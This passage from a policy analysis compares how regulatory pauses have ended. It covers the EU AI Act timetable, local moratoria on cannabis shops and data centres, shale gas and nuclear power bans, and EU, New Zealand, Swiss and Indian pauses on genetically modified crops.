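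The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, stayed much closer to schedule. The code of practice was about ten weeks late but still arrived three weeks before the duties began, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that legislators left those duties on their original timetable. One reason may be that the code has less legal force. It is voluntary, and following it does not give a company the presumption of compliance that a standard would. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for these models. A government can apparently get a usable document in about a year if it accepts one with less legal force.

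### Would a freeze make it faster?

If the EU had banned new high-risk AI systems from the Act's entry into force until the duties applied, the ban would last three years and four months for stand-alone systems and four years for AI in regulated products on the current timetable. These figures are close to the American averages, but they don't reliably predict how long an actual ban would last. The EU could wait because nobody had to stop selling anything. If a ban had been holding up a whole industry, legislators might have pushed the standards bodies much harder or adopted simpler rules.

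The same problem affects nearly all the data above, because agencies wrote most of these rules while the activity continued. A freeze could speed up the work, since firms that can't start have a strong reason to help finish the rules. It could also slow the work, because the agency has less reason to worry about accidents once the activity has stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took two years to write a rule while it withheld licences, less than GAO's average, but one case cannot show which effect is stronger.

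Most of the periods above also end when a rule is published, so they leave out the time that court challenges and the first licences take.

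## Local freezes on building and new businesses

American towns and counties often freeze an activity while they write rules for it, far more often than national governments do. In Oregon alone, more than 160 towns and counties paused the same kind of business in 2014. Local pauses are the closest thing to a large sample, but most people who counted them recorded which rules each place had on a certain date, not how each pause ended.

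### Why towns freeze permits

Zoning rules determine which buildings and businesses a town allows on each piece of land. Changing them usually takes months, because the town has to draft the change, give notice and hold hearings. Developers who dislike the coming rules can use that time to start projects under the old ones, and a project that is far enough along can often stay after the rules change. Announcing stricter rules may therefore prompt the kind of building the town wanted to control.

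An interim ordinance is a temporary zoning law meant to prevent this rush. The council can adopt it quickly, and it blocks new permits while planners write the permanent rules. Planners widely use such freezes "to preserve the status quo while formulating a more permanent development strategy", according to a Supreme Court opinion quoted in the legal handbook chapter *Land Use Moratoria*.

After Washington State's voters legalised cannabis in 2012, cannabis businesses raced to set up while local governments were still deciding whether to allow them, according to MRSC, which advises those governments. Chelan County declared a moratorium on new growers and processors and later changed its zoning, but a company called Seven Hills had already set up before the zoning change. The Washington Supreme Court held that the moratorium had not altered the zoning and that the later change did not cancel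 the company's existing rights.

### How long the law allows

California has one of the stricter limits. Under section 65858 of its Government Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a council can freeze projects for 45 days, extend the freeze by ten months and 15 days, and then extend it by another year. Each step needs a four-fifths vote and a finding of "a current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. Ten days before the freeze expires, the council must publish a report on what it has done about the problem. After two years, the council cannot start another freeze unless something different has happened.

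California's courts have read this law narrowly. Huntington Park froze new charter schools after receiving several inquiries, but a court ruled that inquiries alone are not a threat, according to the law firm Abbott & Kindermann's *Mere Inquiries About Potential Land Uses Is Insufficient* (2019). In *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (1999), the California Court of Appeal held that a city may not use an interim ordinance to stop processing applications. California cities must therefore keep processing them during a freeze, as Alberta's commission did.

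Washington's law is much looser. According to the Washington State Legislature, a freeze can last six months, or a year if the local government has a work plan for its studies, and the council can then renew it for "one or more six-month periods" after a hearing and new findings. The law doesn't limit the number of renewals, except for shoreline freezes, which can be renewed only twice, according to a bill report from the Washington State Legislature (2009). If a town has already sent its new shoreline plan to the state for approval, the freeze continues until the state decides or six months have passed.

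The Oregon Legislature's *Relating to marijuana facilities; and declaring an emergency* describes a bill that let cities and counties freeze medical cannabis dispensaries until a single statewide date, 1 May 2015, if they acted by 1 May 2014.

Some local governments may lack the power to declare a pause. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed freeze on data centres after a state senator threatened legal action and told them that counties had no such power, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

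### Lake Tahoe

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and landowners have argued that even a temporary freeze on building is a taking. The Supreme Court considered this argument in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Lake Tahoe lies on the California-Nevada border, and development on its slopes was washing sediment and nutrients into the clear water. From August 1981 to April 1984, the planning agency stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a regional plan.

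The Court ruled by six votes to three that the 32-month freeze was not automatically a taking, and that courts should look at the circumstances of each case. The majority accepted that a freeze of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it refused to condemn every freeze that long, because the trial court had found that the agency needed the 32 months.

The freeze formally ended when the agency adopted its plan in April 1984, but California sued the same day, arguing that the plan was too weak to protect the lake. A federal court then barred the agency from approving projects under the plan. The order lasted until the agency adopted a revised plan in 1987. Both the order and the revised plan prohibited new construction on sensitive land.

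The legal pause lasted 32 months, but many owners could not build for almost six years, and those with the most fragile lots still could not build afterwards. The majority considered only the 32 months, while Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, counted the whole period. The agency had rules in 1984, but they did not survive in court, so they failed one part of the test for a workable regime.

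### What followed the cannabis pauses

Several states legalised cannabis in the 2010s and let local governments keep shops out. Many towns paused shop openings before deciding whether to allow them. In October 2014, three months after Washington's first legal shops opened, at least 41 of the state's 281 cities had banned cannabis businesses and about 80 had paused them, according to The Daily Herald's *At least 41 cities have banned recreational marijuana shops* (2014).

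Dilley, Hitchcock and colleagues (2017), in *Community-level policy responses to state marijuana legalization in Washington State*, collected the cannabis ordinances of all 39 counties and all 142 cities with more than 3,000 residents. By June 2016, 30 of the counties and 125 of the cities had passed at least one. Zoning rules on where a cannabis business could open were the most common kind, but 30% of the state's residents lived in places with a temporary or permanent ban on shops.

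Dilley and colleagues did not report how individual pauses ended. For *County-Level Recreational Marijuana Policies and Local Policy Changes*, Payán, Brown and Song (2021) collected both older and current county ordinances, but several counties had posted only their latest one, so they based their statistics on the rules in force in April 2019. The best substitute for a record of how each pause ended is a snapshot taken years later, when most local governments had decided. The table combines slides from the National Academies' *Local Cannabis Policy Landscape* with entries from the Massachusetts Cannabis Control Commission's *Municipal Zoning Tracker*.

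| State and date | Limit on pauses | Zoned for shops | Shops banned or paused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, December 2022 | None | 106 (52%) | 75 (37%) | 23 (11%) |
| Oregon, December 2022 | 1 May 2015 | 95 (60%) | 50 (32%) | 13 (8%) |
| Massachusetts, September 2025 | End of 2018, later relaxed | 187 (53%) | 127 (36%) | 37 (11%) |

The figures cover cities and counties in Washington and Oregon, except cities with fewer than 2,000 people, and every city and town in Massachusetts. They include places that never paused, so they don't directly show what share of pauses ended in a ban. A rough estimate is possible for Washington, which had 66 cities with bans or pauses in 2022. If the 41 that had bans in 2014 all kept them, about 25 of the 80 paused cities, or three in ten, would have moved to a ban or stayed paused.

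In Oregon, 142 of 242 cities and 26 of 36 counties used the one-year freeze, according to The Columbian. That is 60% of the state's cities and counties, and 32% had a ban in 2022. Even if every place with a ban had paused first, only about half of the pauses would have ended in a ban. The comparison is loose because the pauses covered medical dispensaries, while the later bans covered shops selling to any adult.

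In Massachusetts, too, most of the pauses still running in July 2018 probably ended in zoning rules. By then, 170 communities had declared a pause, 50 of those pauses had expired, and 101 communities had voted for some kind of ban, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association. Seven years later, 113 communities had a full ban and 14 prohibited only shops, so the number with some kind of ban had risen by 26, compared with the 120 pauses still running in 2018. More of those pauses may have ended in bans if many towns had already voted for a ban while their pause was in force, or if other towns had since repealed theirs.

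Pauses could be short. Tacoma, Washington, stopped accepting applications for new cannabis shops in January 2016 but let existing shops stay open, according to the law firm Foster Garvey's *Tacoma Passes Moratorium on New Retail Stores, Medical Cooperatives* (2016). Before the end of the year, the city had adopted rules on how far shops must be from places such as parks and libraries. West Bridgewater, Massachusetts, paused for about 18 months and now has a ban. Lynnwood, Washington, had a moratorium in 2014 and still had no shops nine years after the state legalised cannabis, although the state had allocated it four licences, according to the Lynnwood Times.

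The middle column of the table overstates the number of workable regimes, because zoning rules do not guarantee that anyone opens a shop. Some bans are later reversed. About 30 Oregon cities and counties that had opted out voted in November 2016 to allow at least some cannabis businesses, according to Leafly's *Oregon Cities Setting Rules After Locals OK Legal Cannabis*. In Washington, the share of residents living under a ban or pause fell from 30% in 2016 to 20% in 2022.

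Other places have shown little interest in changing. *Background of Current Bans and Moratoriums* (2022), a briefing for a Washington State task force, lists 14 cities and counties with 19 unused shop licences between them. When officials contacted them, five asked for more information, four were not interested and five did not reply.

A local ban also restricts residents less than a national one, because they can buy cannabis in the next town. That makes it easier for a council to end a pause with a ban, so a third may be too high an estimate of the share of national pauses that end that way. On the other hand, the states had already set up agencies to license and inspect cannabis businesses, so a town had to decide only where shops could go, which is far less work than writing a licensing system.

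### Whether a legal cap produces rules on time

Some local governments in Oregon wrote rules because the state had fixed a date for the freezes to end. Deschutes County had included the date in its ordinance, and its staff proposed permanent rules because the freeze was about to expire, according to the county's *Marijuana Dispensary Regulations*. The county scheduled the public hearing for 8 April 2015, about three weeks before the deadline.

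Some local governments were not ready by the date in the state law. Umatilla County had given itself a year, but that was not enough, and in April it voted to extend its moratorium to the end of 2015, eight months past the state's date. That month, Olson (2015) found in *Much of Oregon Set for Messy Grand Re-Opening* that the status of shops in most counties was still unsettled, and that only a third of Oregonians lived where dispensaries could operate. Closed businesses had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars while still paying their leases.

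Oregon's voters had by then also legalised cannabis for all adults, and local governments could opt out of the new retail sales. More than 70 had done so by December 2015 (Spokane Public Radio, *More Than 70 Oregon Communities Ban Retail Marijuana Sales*, 2015). A council that had run out of time to write rules could therefore ban sales instead, which takes much less drafting.

In Massachusetts, the attorney general, Maura Healey, whose office reviews town bylaws, limited how long towns could freeze new marijuana businesses. Her office had warned that freezes beyond 2018 "could be viewed as unconstitutional", but in June 2018 she allowed another year, according to Cannabis Business Executive (2018). In WBUR's *Under Mass. Attorney General Decision, Marijuana Moratoriums Can Last Longer* (2018), an advocate for legalisation called the claim that towns needed more time "a fiction", arguing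 that they had zoned for alcohol and tobacco for years.

Some towns had a better reason for delay. One wrote in its bylaw, published on eCode360, that the state's regulations had been due in October 2017 but were not final until early 2018. Long extensions were still uncommon. In July 2018, only six of the 170 pauses were set to end after December 2018. The state's tracker now lists no town as paused, though six were still planning their zoning.

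Washington has no cap on renewals, but most councils did not renew forever. The number of cities with a ban or pause fell from about 121 in October 2014 to about 88 in a Washington State Legislature bill analysis for the 2015–16 session. A council can also leave the matter open for years, as Lynnwood's did.

Bans ended up about equally common in all three states, despite their very different limits on pauses. This suggests that a limit affects when a local government decides more than what it decides, but the evidence is weak because the states differ in other ways. The evidence also lacks a count of how California's freezes ended, which would be the best test because the state's two-year limit is hard to escape.

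### Data centres

Since 2025, local governments have paused new data centres, the large computing facilities that run AI models, mostly over electricity prices, water and noise. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, gives the highest count: more than 300 temporary and permanent bans since 2023, the great majority of them from 2026. An incomplete list from the National League of Cities had 76 attempted or successful bans by August 2026, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*. By then, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*.

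Most of the pauses are officially short. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that between February and the summer of 2026, more than 30 local governments in North Carolina declared data center moratoriums of several months to a year. Charlotte, the state's largest city, chose 150 days.

Few pauses have run their full course. St. Charles, Missouri, was one of the first cities to pause data centres, for a year from August 2025, and it has since adopted a permanent ban. So have Marshall County, Indiana, and Monterey Park, California. These three bans are weak evidence of how other pauses will end, because the first places to act may have been the most opposed to data centres. At least 28 cities and counties have adopted rules for data centres instead, though some may have done so without pausing first. Several other local governments withdrew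 or replaced their pauses early after developers sued, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

The pauses have stopped very little construction so far. They have held up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. One reason is that governments increasingly act before anyone has proposed a project (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Planners can then write rules without fighting a particular developer, but they also have no applicant pressing them to finish.

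Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide pause on new data centres, in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed one by executive order on 14 July. It covers data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts, and the state's environmental agency must hold most permit applications incomplete on that day, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and does not affect local permits.

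New York's pause on new hyperscale data centres has two conditions for ending. The Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* promised a halt of "up to one year". The order also tells officials to hold applications until another agency finishes a statement on the environmental effects of data centres, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). If the statement takes more than a year, the length of the pause will depend on which condition prevails. An industry group called even twelve months "far too long" in WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature had already passed a stricter one-year pause that applies to data centres of 20 megawatts or more, and Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it.

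In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities, as Reason reported. Residents of some places have petitioned for public votes on projects, and a few local officials have faced recall elections over their positions, according to Farmington Voice. Councils whose pauses expire in 2027 will face this opposition when they choose between rules and a ban, and the bargaining models predict that such pauses will be hard to end with licences.

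## Comparing places that paused shale gas or nuclear power

Towns that paused cannabis shops or data centres differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell why some chose a ban. Shale gas allows a closer comparison because governments on four continents paused the same technique within about a decade and had access to the same research. A second set of cases comes from the many American states that stopped new nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s, some of which have recently reversed that decision.

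Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, pumps water, sand and chemicals into a well at high enough pressure to crack the rock and release trapped oil or gas. Combined with wells that turn sideways through a layer of shale, it made gas profitable to extract from rock that ordinary drilling could not exploit. Opponents feared polluted drinking water, dirty air, heavy traffic and small earthquakes.

### How the shale gas pauses ended

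The table measures each pause from the first halt to the decision that ended it. England has two rows because it paused twice.

| Place | Start | Exit condition | End | Duration | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | July 2008 | Finished environmental review | December 2014 | 6 years 5 months | Prohibition, in statute since 2020 |
| Maryland | June 2011 | Study and rules, later a fixed date | April 2017 | 5 years 10 months | Prohibition |
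| Victoria | August 2012 | National standards, later an inquiry | March 2017 | 4 years 7 months | Prohibition, in the state constitution since 2021 |
| Northern Territory | September 2016 | Inquiry | April 2018 | 19 months | Workable regime for exploration |
| Western Australia | September 2017 | Inquiry | November 2018 | 15 months | Regime on paper, with bans in some regions |
| England, first pause | May 2011 | Study of earthquakes | December 2012 | 18 months | Workable regime until 2019 |
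| England, second pause | November 2019 | "Compelling new evidence" | None | 7 years so far | Still frozen |
| Scotland | January 2015 | Research and public consultation | October 2017 | 2 years 8 months | Prohibition through planning policy |
| Quebec | March 2011 | Environmental assessment | September 2018 | 7 years 6 months | Prohibition, extended to all oil and gas in 2022 |
| Nova Scotia | April 2011 | Review | September 2014 | 3 years 5 months | Prohibition, lifted in 2025 |
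| South Africa | April 2011 | Task force report | September 2012 | 17 months | Lapse |

Six of the eleven pauses ended in a ban, compared with perhaps a third of the local cannabis pauses. The eleven are well-known cases, and bans attract attention, so the share of all shale gas pauses that ended in a ban may be lower.

How a pause ended is more clearly related to how long it lasted. The four pauses that governments lifted all lasted less than 20 months, and the six that ended in prohibition all lasted more than 30 months. A long pause may make a ban more likely because opponents have time to organise and companies leave. Alternatively, governments that wanted the gas may have ordered quick studies. Eleven cases are too few to separate these explanations, but New York's history gives some support to the first.

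### New York

The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) ran the review and decided how to act on it. Its existing review of gas drilling dated from 1992, before companies combined horizontal wells with fracking on a large scale, so in 2008 it began a supplement. In the meantime, it approved none of the applications it had for the new kind of well. This de facto pause became official in 2010, when Governor David Paterson ordered DEC to issue no permits until the review was final.

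DEC published a first draft in September 2009. Public commenters were so concerned about drinking water that Paterson ordered another. The second draft, published in September 2011, would have allowed fracking in much of the state. It would have barred drilling in the areas that supply water to New York City and Syracuse, on state-owned land and near the main aquifers, according to New York State DEC's *DEC Issues Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement on High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2015). DEC also proposed regulations that year, so New York seemed to be heading for licensing.

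In September 2012, New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) asked the state's health department whether the proposed safeguards were adequate to protect public health. DEC abandoned the draft regulations in 2013, before the health review was finished. *New York State Department of Health Completes Review of High-volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (New York State DEC, 2014) describes the cabinet meeting on 17 December 2014 at which the health department gave its answer. Health officials had read the scientific literature, consulted outside experts and visited other states. They were unsure which illnesses fracking might cause, how likely these were and whether the safeguards would prevent them, and they expected it to take years to find out. Howard Zucker, the acting health commissioner, recommended against going ahead and said he would not let his own family live near fracking.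 Joe Martens, the head of DEC, announced at the same meeting that he would prohibit it.

The case for licensing had weakened during the pause. In the model of waiting described earlier, a delay helps because questions get answered in the meantime. DEC had studied Pennsylvania, where companies were already fracking the same shale, and had visited the site of a spill there, but its *Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2015) concluded that uncertainty about the harm had been "growing over time". DEC also kept considering stricter safeguards, which would have closed more land to drilling and raised the industry's costs. In 2014 the state's highest court confirmed that towns could ban fracking through zoning, and Martens cited the growing number of local bans as a reason to expect smaller economic benefits.

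Critics thought the outcome was settled well before DEC issued its final findings in 2015. An article in National Law Review called the findings a "fait accompli" based on "somewhat vague assertions of unquantified public health risk".

Officials presented the ban as provisional. Zucker wanted to wait for more research, and Martens told legislators in January 2015 that the state could revisit the decision "at any time", according to the campaign group Toxics Targeting. But the December announcement set no date for doing so, and the ban became harder to reverse in 2020, when the legislature put it into law. Four years later, after a Texas company proposed fracking with carbon dioxide instead of water, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill to prohibit that too, according to WAMC's *Hochul signs bill expanding New York's fracking ban* (2024).

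Supporters of fracking were campaigning in July 2026 to reverse New York's ban (Clukey 2026, *Fracking backers eye reversing New York's 12-year-old ban*). In September, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, promised to lift it (Adams 2026, *Blakeman slams Hochul's energy rebates and vows to lift fracking ban*). A governor could have reversed the 2014 decision through DEC, but changing the 2020 law also requires the legislature.

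### The Northern Territory

Australia's Northern Territory paused fracking on 14 September 2016, weeks after the Labor Party won an election there. In December the new government set up an independent inquiry led by Rachel Pepper, a judge from outside the territory, with a panel of mostly scientists. It asked them to identify the risks of shale gas and determine whether and how the industry and its regulators could reduce them to an acceptable level.

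The panel published a draft final report in December 2017 and held more hearings in early 2018, according to the timeline in the Northern Territory fracking inquiry's *Response to recommendations*. It received more than 1,200 submissions in all. The Northern Territory Government's *Government accepts all recommendations of the inquiry* reports that the final report came out on 27 March 2018 and concluded that the risks would be acceptable if the government carried out all 135 recommendations.

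Pepper called the recommendations "a complete package" but took no position on whether to lift the pause, which was for the government to decide (Oil & Gas Journal, *Fracing inquiry report handed to Northern Territory*, 2018). Three weeks later, on 17 April, the government accepted every recommendation and lifted the pause (Northern Territory Government, *Is hydraulic fracturing safe*).

Most of the rules still had to be written. The inquiry had said that some of its recommendations had to be in place before exploration and others only before production. The government amended its petroleum laws and commissioned studies of the environment before drilling. It declared the work complete in May 2023, according to the Northern Territory Government's *Hydraulic fracturing*. The pause had lasted 19 months, and carrying out the recommendations took another five years.

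Both sides had doubts about the package. UGCenter reported that the gas industry's association welcomed the main conclusion but said that some of the recommendations concerned national policy and that the Territory could not carry them out. The Arid Lands Environment Centre, a local campaign group, did not believe any rules could make the risks acceptable. In *Fracking the Climate No Solution for the Territory*, it also objected that the government could lift the pause three months before it had a plan for carrying out the recommendations.

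### Whether anyone drilled

Companies returned to the Northern Territory. Origin Energy and Santos were drilling or fracking exploration wells by the end of 2019, and others followed. None of the wells was in commercial production by the end of 2025, more than seven years after the pause ended.

Western Australia also held an independent inquiry and lifted its pause, but it allowed fracking only under existing petroleum titles, which covered about 2% of the state. It gave farmers and Aboriginal landowners the right to refuse production on their land. No company had fracked a well under these rules by the end of 2025.

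South Africa lifted its pause before it had written rules for fracking. It issued regulations in 2015, but in 2019 the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld a decision to strike them down because the mining minister had no power to make them. No company had drilled for shale gas there by the end of 2025.

England's first pause began after fracking by the company Cuadrilla caused small earthquakes near Blackpool. The government lifted the pause in December 2012 and required companies to stop pumping if they caused a tremor above a low threshold. Almost six years passed before Cuadrilla fracked another well. In August 2019 it caused a stronger tremor, of magnitude 2.9, and the government paused fracking again that November. England had therefore tried allowing an activity, watching it and stopping it if the results were bad. The regulator could stop it with little disruption because only one company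 was fracking, at one site.

Liz Truss's government lifted the second pause in 2022, and Rishi Sunak's restored it about five weeks later. It was still in force in September 2026, according to *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026), an article on Drill or Drop, a news site that covers onshore drilling. The government plans a law to end new onshore exploration and production licences. But the pause applies only to operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total, and companies want to carry out smaller operations at three sites. The energy minister says these don't carry the same safety risks as larger ones, while opponents call the threshold a loophole.

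Courts can invalidate bans as well as licensing rules. California stopped approving fracking permits in 2021 and banned fracking by regulation in 2024. In October 2026 a county court tentatively ruled the ban invalid, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Tentative Court Decision Invalidates California’s Landmark Fracking Ban* (2026). The judge thought the state had not explained why the harms justified a complete ban instead of limits or case-by-case refusals.

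### Nuclear plants and a condition no state can meet

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Work could continue on plants already under construction, and one of them, Diablo Canyon, still operates.

This exit condition is unusual because nobody in California can satisfy it. A company cannot end the pause by designing a safer reactor or offering to pay for storage, because only the federal government can approve a permanent disposal site. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. No such site exists yet, so the pause has lasted 50 years.

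Two electricity companies challenged California's law, arguing that it intruded on the regulation of nuclear safety, which federal law reserves to the federal government. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). California had given an economic reason for the law. If a plant had nowhere to send its waste, storage could become very expensive or the plant might have to close, and customers would pay for it. States have traditionally decided whether a power plant is needed and worth its price. The Court accepted California's explanation without looking for a hidden motive, but said that a state could not impose such a halt because of fears about radiation.

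Other states adopted their own limits. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, counts fourteen states in all and sorts their laws into four types: outright bans, requirements for approval by the legislature, requirements for approval by referendum, and halts until a permanent federal waste site exists. The U.S. Department of Energy gives Minnesota as an example of an outright ban, while Massachusetts requires a statewide vote, among other conditions.

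Six states have fully repealed their limits, according to the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute in *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*:

| State | Full repeal |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2016 |
| Kentucky | 2017 |
| Montana | 2021 |
| West Virginia | 2022 |
| Illinois | 2026 |
| New Jersey | 2026 |

These repeals came about because legislators dropped the waste-disposal condition or replaced it with one that a company could meet, not because the federal government had solved the waste problem. New Jersey's old law required a federally approved disposal method, a condition that "could not be met", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion*. Since April 2026, the state has been able to approve a plant that stores its waste safely and in line with federal rules.

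Illinois lifted its ban on new nuclear reactors in stages. Governor J.B. Pritzker vetoed a full repeal in 2023 (Morgan Lewis, *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation*, 2025), but later that year he agreed to allow small reactors. The state lifted the rest of the ban at the beginning of 2026.

Eight states still have long-standing limits on nuclear power: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* adds that Connecticut has partly lifted its limit and that New York's now covers only parts of Long Island. Some of the eight are considering changes, but a December 2025 study in Hawaii recommended keeping the state's limit (Kaufman 2026, *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power*). In New York, Governor Hochul wants more nuclear power, but a Democratic state senator plans to propose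 a new two-year pause, Bloomberg Government reported in *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

Repeal had not led to construction of a new power reactor in any of the first four states by the end of 2025. New Jersey has removed its limit, and a July 2026 law also sets up a competition to build at least 1,100 megawatts of nuclear capacity. The state must ask developers for proposals by 9 January 2027 and make final decisions before 8 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A winning project would also need a federal licence.

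The state limits may have prevented less construction than their length suggests. American companies started and finished only two power reactors between 2000 and 2025, both in Georgia, although most states had no limit. For much of this time hardly anyone wanted to build reactors, so few people had a reason to fight for repeal. That changed when electricity demand began to rise quickly. A pause whose exit condition is never met can therefore last for decades because the activity it stops is unprofitable, then end quickly once the activity becomes profitable.

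### Why the endings differ

The amount of gas in the ground does not explain the shale gas outcomes well. New York expected an average of 1,600 or more well applications a year and still chose a ban, while companies drilled thousands of wells into the same rock in Pennsylvania. South Africa had some of the world's highest early estimates of shale gas, but no wells were drilled there. A ban does give up less where there is little gas, which may have made bans easier to pass in Maryland, where only the far west of the state has gas-bearing shale, and in Victoria, where nobody had proved there was any gas worth extracting.

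Party control explains even less for shale gas. Labor governments in Australia banned fracking in Victoria and lifted pauses in the Northern Territory and Western Australia. In England, a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats lifted the first pause, and later Conservative governments imposed the second, lifted it and brought it back. A Republican governor signed Maryland's ban.

Party mattered more for nuclear power, at least at first. Republican governors signed the first four repeals, but Democrats signed the two in 2026. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) links the Democrats' shift to rising demand for electricity and shrinking federal support for renewables. New Jersey's legislature passed the July law unanimously, according to WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Signs Legislation Launching Procurement Process for New Nuclear Energy*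 (2026). Party seems to have affected when states acted, though rising demand gave both parties a reason to act.

The best evidence that public opposition is linked to restrictions comes from *Fractured politics* (Van de Graaf, Haesebrouck and Debaere, 2018). It compares shale gas rules in 16 European Union countries to find which combinations of conditions consistently accompany a given outcome. The conditions are energy security, competitiveness, the parties in government, public opinion, the powers of different levels of government and democratic tradition. High public concern on its own was consistently associated with restrictive rules, while the other conditions mattered only in combination. A comparison of 16 countries cannot prove that concern caused the restrictions, and a government's own warnings can also increase public concern.

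The Northern Territory does not fit this pattern. The inquiry reported that most participants opposed fracking, but the government still allowed it, possibly because the gas lies under a thinly populated area far from most voters. New York's shale lies under hundreds of towns, many of which had the power to ban drilling.

The remaining explanation is the design of the inquiry. Goldthau, in *The Politics of Shale Gas in Eastern Europe*, attributes the differences between countries to their procedures, whom they include and whether the government has a strong narrative for its policy. The inquiries in New York and the Northern Territory had different questions to answer. New York's health officials had to judge whether a set of safeguards was adequate, so uncertainty counted against fracking. The Northern Territory's panel had to work out what would make the risks acceptable, so it responded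 to uncertainty by recommending more studies and stricter rules. The panel also had about three more years of research to draw on, but New York did not reopen the question when that research appeared.

In Maryland, a favourable study did not lead to fracking. State officials studied the practice for three years and concluded in late 2014 that strict rules could reduce the risks to an acceptable level, much as the Northern Territory's panel did later. But the governor who had ordered the study was about to leave office. The legislature then barred permits until October 2017 and told officials to have rules ready by October 2016. They published draft rules in 2016, but the state banned fracking in spring 2017, six months before permits could have been issued. In the Northern Territory, the government that had ordered the inquiry was still in power when it ended, and acted on its findings in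 three weeks.

Even so, the form of an inquiry may depend on what the government already wants. A government that hopes to allow drilling has good reason to ask how to make it safe, while a wary one can ask for proof that it is safe. The comparison supports asking experts a question they can answer and having someone ready to decide soon afterwards, but it cannot show that the same inquiry would have led New York to license fracking.

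The Canadian province of New Brunswick paused fracking in December 2014 and set five conditions for lifting the pause, including public acceptance, consultation with First Nations and a plan for waste water. Premier Susan Holt opposed fracking when she was elected in 2024, but in August 2026 she announced a five-month review of whether to allow it. As Global News reported in *New Brunswick to review lifting natural gas moratorium*, she gave American tariffs and growing demand for energy as reasons, and said no company had a project ready to go ahead. The findings are due in January 2027.

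## Comparing places that paused genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes have been altered in a laboratory, went on sale in the mid-1990s. Most resist insects or survive a weedkiller. The European Union, New Zealand, Switzerland and India each later paused at least some of them, and none of the four now has a working system for licensing farmers to grow new ones. However, the EU regularly approves GM crops for import under the same law that covers growing them.

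| Place | Start | Exit condition | End | Duration | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, imports | June 1999 | Labelling and traceability rules | May 2004 | 4 years 11 months | Workable regime |
| EU, cultivation | June 1999 | Labelling and traceability rules | May 2004 | 4 years 11 months | Regime on paper |
| New Zealand | October 2001 | Fixed date | October 2003 | 2 years | Regime on paper |
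| Switzerland | November 2005 | Fixed date, renewed five times | None | 21 years so far | Still frozen |
| India, Bt brinjal | February 2010 | Studies that satisfy the public and professionals | None | Almost 17 years so far | Still frozen |

### How the EU stopped approving crops

By June 1999, the EU had not approved a GM crop since April 1998, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). Environment ministers agreed that June on the outline of a stricter law that would limit approvals to ten years and require companies to trace and label GM products, according to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations* (1999). France also wanted a formal moratorium, but the ministers rejected it after Britain objected that it would be illegal, The Independent reported.

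Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg then issued their own declaration, which EU.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces. They wanted new approvals suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling and traceability. The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

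The five countries had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where the ministers meet, and 26 were enough to block an approval. But their votes alone could not have stopped approvals, because the European Commission could approve a product if ministers failed to agree. It had done so with an insect-resistant maize in 1997, but this time it held back too.

Seven other governments declared separately that they would approve nothing until someone had demonstrated that GM products had "no adverse effect" on health or the environment. This condition was harder to meet than the one set by the five blocking countries. Legislators could meet the five countries' condition, but researchers can hardly prove that a product does no harm, even if they look for harm and find none.

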